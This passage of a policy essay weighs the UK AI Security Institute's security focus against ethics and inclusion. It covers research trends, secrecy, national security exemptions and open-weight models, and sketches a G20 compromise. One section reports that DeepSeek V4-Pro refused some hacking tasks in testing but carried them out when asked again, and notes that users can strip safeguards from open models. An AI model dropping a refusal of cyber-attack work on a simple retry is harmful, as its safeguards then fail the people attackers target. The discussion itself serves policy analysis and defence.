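A focus on security could push out ethics and inclusion because a minister has only a few minutes in a summit speech and a research institute has a fixed number of staff. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked for this effect in research by using language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on AI ethics. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only eight safety papers mentioned race.

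The contrast between 11% and 78% comes partly from the method. Silva assigned each paper to a single category and defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, so a paper about biased lending would usually count as ethics even if it also concerned safety. Safety research may also have grown without taking anything from ethics, because the whole field nearly tripled in size. Stronger evidence comes from AI companies' own safety frameworks, because engineers will build the tests that their company's rules require. Silva notes that most of these frameworks set triggers for weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control but none for discrimination.

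Secrecy is another drawback. AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and aims, and its research agenda leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science. Withholding details makes sense for weapons research, but it means people can't challenge tests they don't know about. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the lack of any rule requiring AISI to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses to share a model before release. The government could publish these refusals at little risk, because doing so would reveal nothing about how to build a weapon.

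Calling something a security matter can also weaken people's legal protection, because the Council of Europe's AI convention has an exemption for national security. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to look for organised fraud and wrongly flags claimants from one ethnic group. If the UK ratified the convention, it would normally help those people challenge the result. But if ministers had classed the programme as national security, the government could refuse to apply the convention. The claimants could still rely on equality law and the right to privacy, but they would have fewer ways to find out what had happened.

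Poorer countries may lose influence too. AISI says it gives its findings mainly to the rest of the British government, the US government and "national security partners", while also engaging with many other countries. Kyle told Parliament that the institute would share its research "with our allies". Intelligence agencies have good reasons to work this way, but many countries that will use AI are not close British allies. If the UK decides with its allies which risks matter, governments in Africa or South Asia may not see those priorities until they are asked to sign an agreement.

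### How security can support ethics and inclusion

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that AI safety should include social harms such as bias, surveillance and economic damage, as well as catastrophic ones, and that researchers who study the two kinds of harm should cooperate more. Its argument is that if policymakers ignore a kind of harm because experts don't call it a safety issue, broadening the definition could reduce that harm.

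Fair access to AI often depends on protecting it from attack. A rural clinic might use AI to read X-rays because it can't afford a radiologist. If criminals lock its computers, the patients lose the service. The clinic is also less likely than a large hospital to have a backup or a security team. Government spending on cyber defence supports inclusion when it reaches places like this, but does little if it goes only to ministries and the largest companies.

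The UK's work on child sexual abuse images also serves both aims. Kyle presented it as security work, but it protects the rights and privacy of children, who have almost no power of their own. AISI's studies of political persuasion serve both aims too, since voters can't choose freely if a chatbot is deceiving them.

Shared testing can benefit countries that have no testing institute. A published test result is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily be kept from using it. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint British and American test of a Chinese model. A government in Ghana or Peru could read it for free before deciding whether to let its ministries use the model. AISI has also released Inspect, its testing software, for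 anyone to use.

These benefits are smaller for a government without computers and trained staff. A health ministry also can't use a test of hacking ability to find out whether a model gives accurate advice in the local language. The UK would need to help other countries run their own tests, on questions that matter to them.

Burnham's offer of November 2026 could make AI governance more inclusive. The Prime Minister's Office quoted him as saying he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of AISI to other countries. He did not say which countries could apply, whether they could choose what to test, or who would pay. AISI probably can't let foreign officials examine unreleased models, because companies share those models voluntarily and on their own terms. It could still train evaluators, lend staff and help write tests. If the help goes mainly to existing partners and covers only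 the dangers that worry Britain, it will do much less for inclusion.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that even a selfish security policy can help other countries. A country that fears biological attack may require its AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which also protects countries that had no say in the rule. The effect reverses when a government sees AI mainly as a way to defeat a rival, because it then has reasons to build faster, take fewer precautions and share less.

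International texts offer some evidence that security doesn't have to compete with ethics and inclusion. The governments at Seoul said more about both severe risks and inclusion than those at Bletchley, while the New Delhi declaration dropped references to both specific dangers and human rights. Governments can always add a paragraph to a declaration. Competition is more serious inside institutions, because a researcher who spends a year on cyber attacks can't spend it on discrimination. The evidence that security has displaced research on bias at AISI is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has displaced inclusion in the texts the UK signs.

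### A test case: open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a more concrete example of the conflict. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes benefits of these models that overlap closely with the inclusivity principles. A health ministry could run such a model on its own computers, so patients' records would never leave the country. It could also adapt the model to a local language, and no foreign company could later change or withdraw it.

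Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, against $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A difference that large could determine whether a government with a small budget uses AI.

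But this comparison used hacking tasks, and criminals pay the same low prices. Publishing a model openly also removes most of the tools a developer has for stopping them. The company can't watch how people use the model on their own machines or ban a customer, and users can remove the safeguards. Sometimes they don't need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, then did them when the testers asked again.

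AISI calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible". It describes the lag of several months between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but only defenders who can use the best closed models get the full benefit. A bank in London might use a leading model during those months to find and fix its own weaknesses, while a bank in a country where the model is unavailable or too expensive would later face the same attackers without that preparation. Wider access to closed models for defence would serve both security and inclusion in this case, because it would make both banks safer.

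Developers may be able to remove a model's most dangerous abilities before publishing it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Moonshot AI said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. The model still roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Nobody outside the company knows how the model performed without the curbs, so they may have made some difference, but the published model is still a very capable hacking tool.

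Another method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tried this on open-weight models that work with proteins, which are useful in medicine but could also help someone design a toxin. It found that the method reduced the models' dangerous abilities while largely preserving the useful ones. Further training on the missing material might undo the protection. The method still helps, because many amateurs could not do that training, though a skilled laboratory probably could.

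### What a compromise text could settle

Governments could agree on many measures without giving up either security or inclusion. In a G20 text, they could ask developers to test a model for severe risks before publishing its weights, and to release a summary of the results that any country could read. They could also support data filtering in biology, where there is some evidence that it works. Richer countries could pay for cyber defences in poorer ones and arrange for hospitals, banks and power companies there to use the strongest closed models for defence. The British government would get earlier warning of risks, and attackers would have fewer easy targets. Developing countries would get money, information and access to closed models, and could keep using most open ones.

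Such a text would also need to specify which harms the tests cover. Tests for discrimination and for accuracy in widely spoken languages would add some cost but wouldn't weaken the tests for hacking or weapons. If the signatories wrote only "safety", each government could interpret the word in its own way, as Guo and Zhang's argument suggests. Governments would find it harder to agree on a list of tests, but each would know what it had accepted.

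No wording can satisfy both sides when a developer can't separate what makes a model very useful from what makes it very dangerous. Suppose a new model writes excellent software in Hausa and Bengali and can also take over a hospital's network without help. Publishing the weights would let millions of people build their own tools, but would also make the model available to any criminal gang that wanted it. Withholding them would protect the hospital but leave those people dependent on a foreign company.

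The developer could offer free use of the model through its own website, with safeguards. This would give people most of the practical benefit and might satisfy a government that mainly wants affordable services, but not one that wants to keep its data at home or fears losing the service in a political dispute. The Paris signatories wanted AI to be both "open" and "secure" but did not say what should happen when a model can't be both.

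The governments would also have to choose who decides. If AISI and its partner institutes decided, India and Brazil would have no vote, since neither belongs to the network. If the G20 decided by consensus, one country could block any restriction, and a developer might publish the model before the talks finished. A panel with members from rich and poor countries could advise on the evidence, but its members might still disagree about how much risk to hospitals is worth accepting for wider access. The UK has not said what level of risk would justify keeping an open-weight model from the public.
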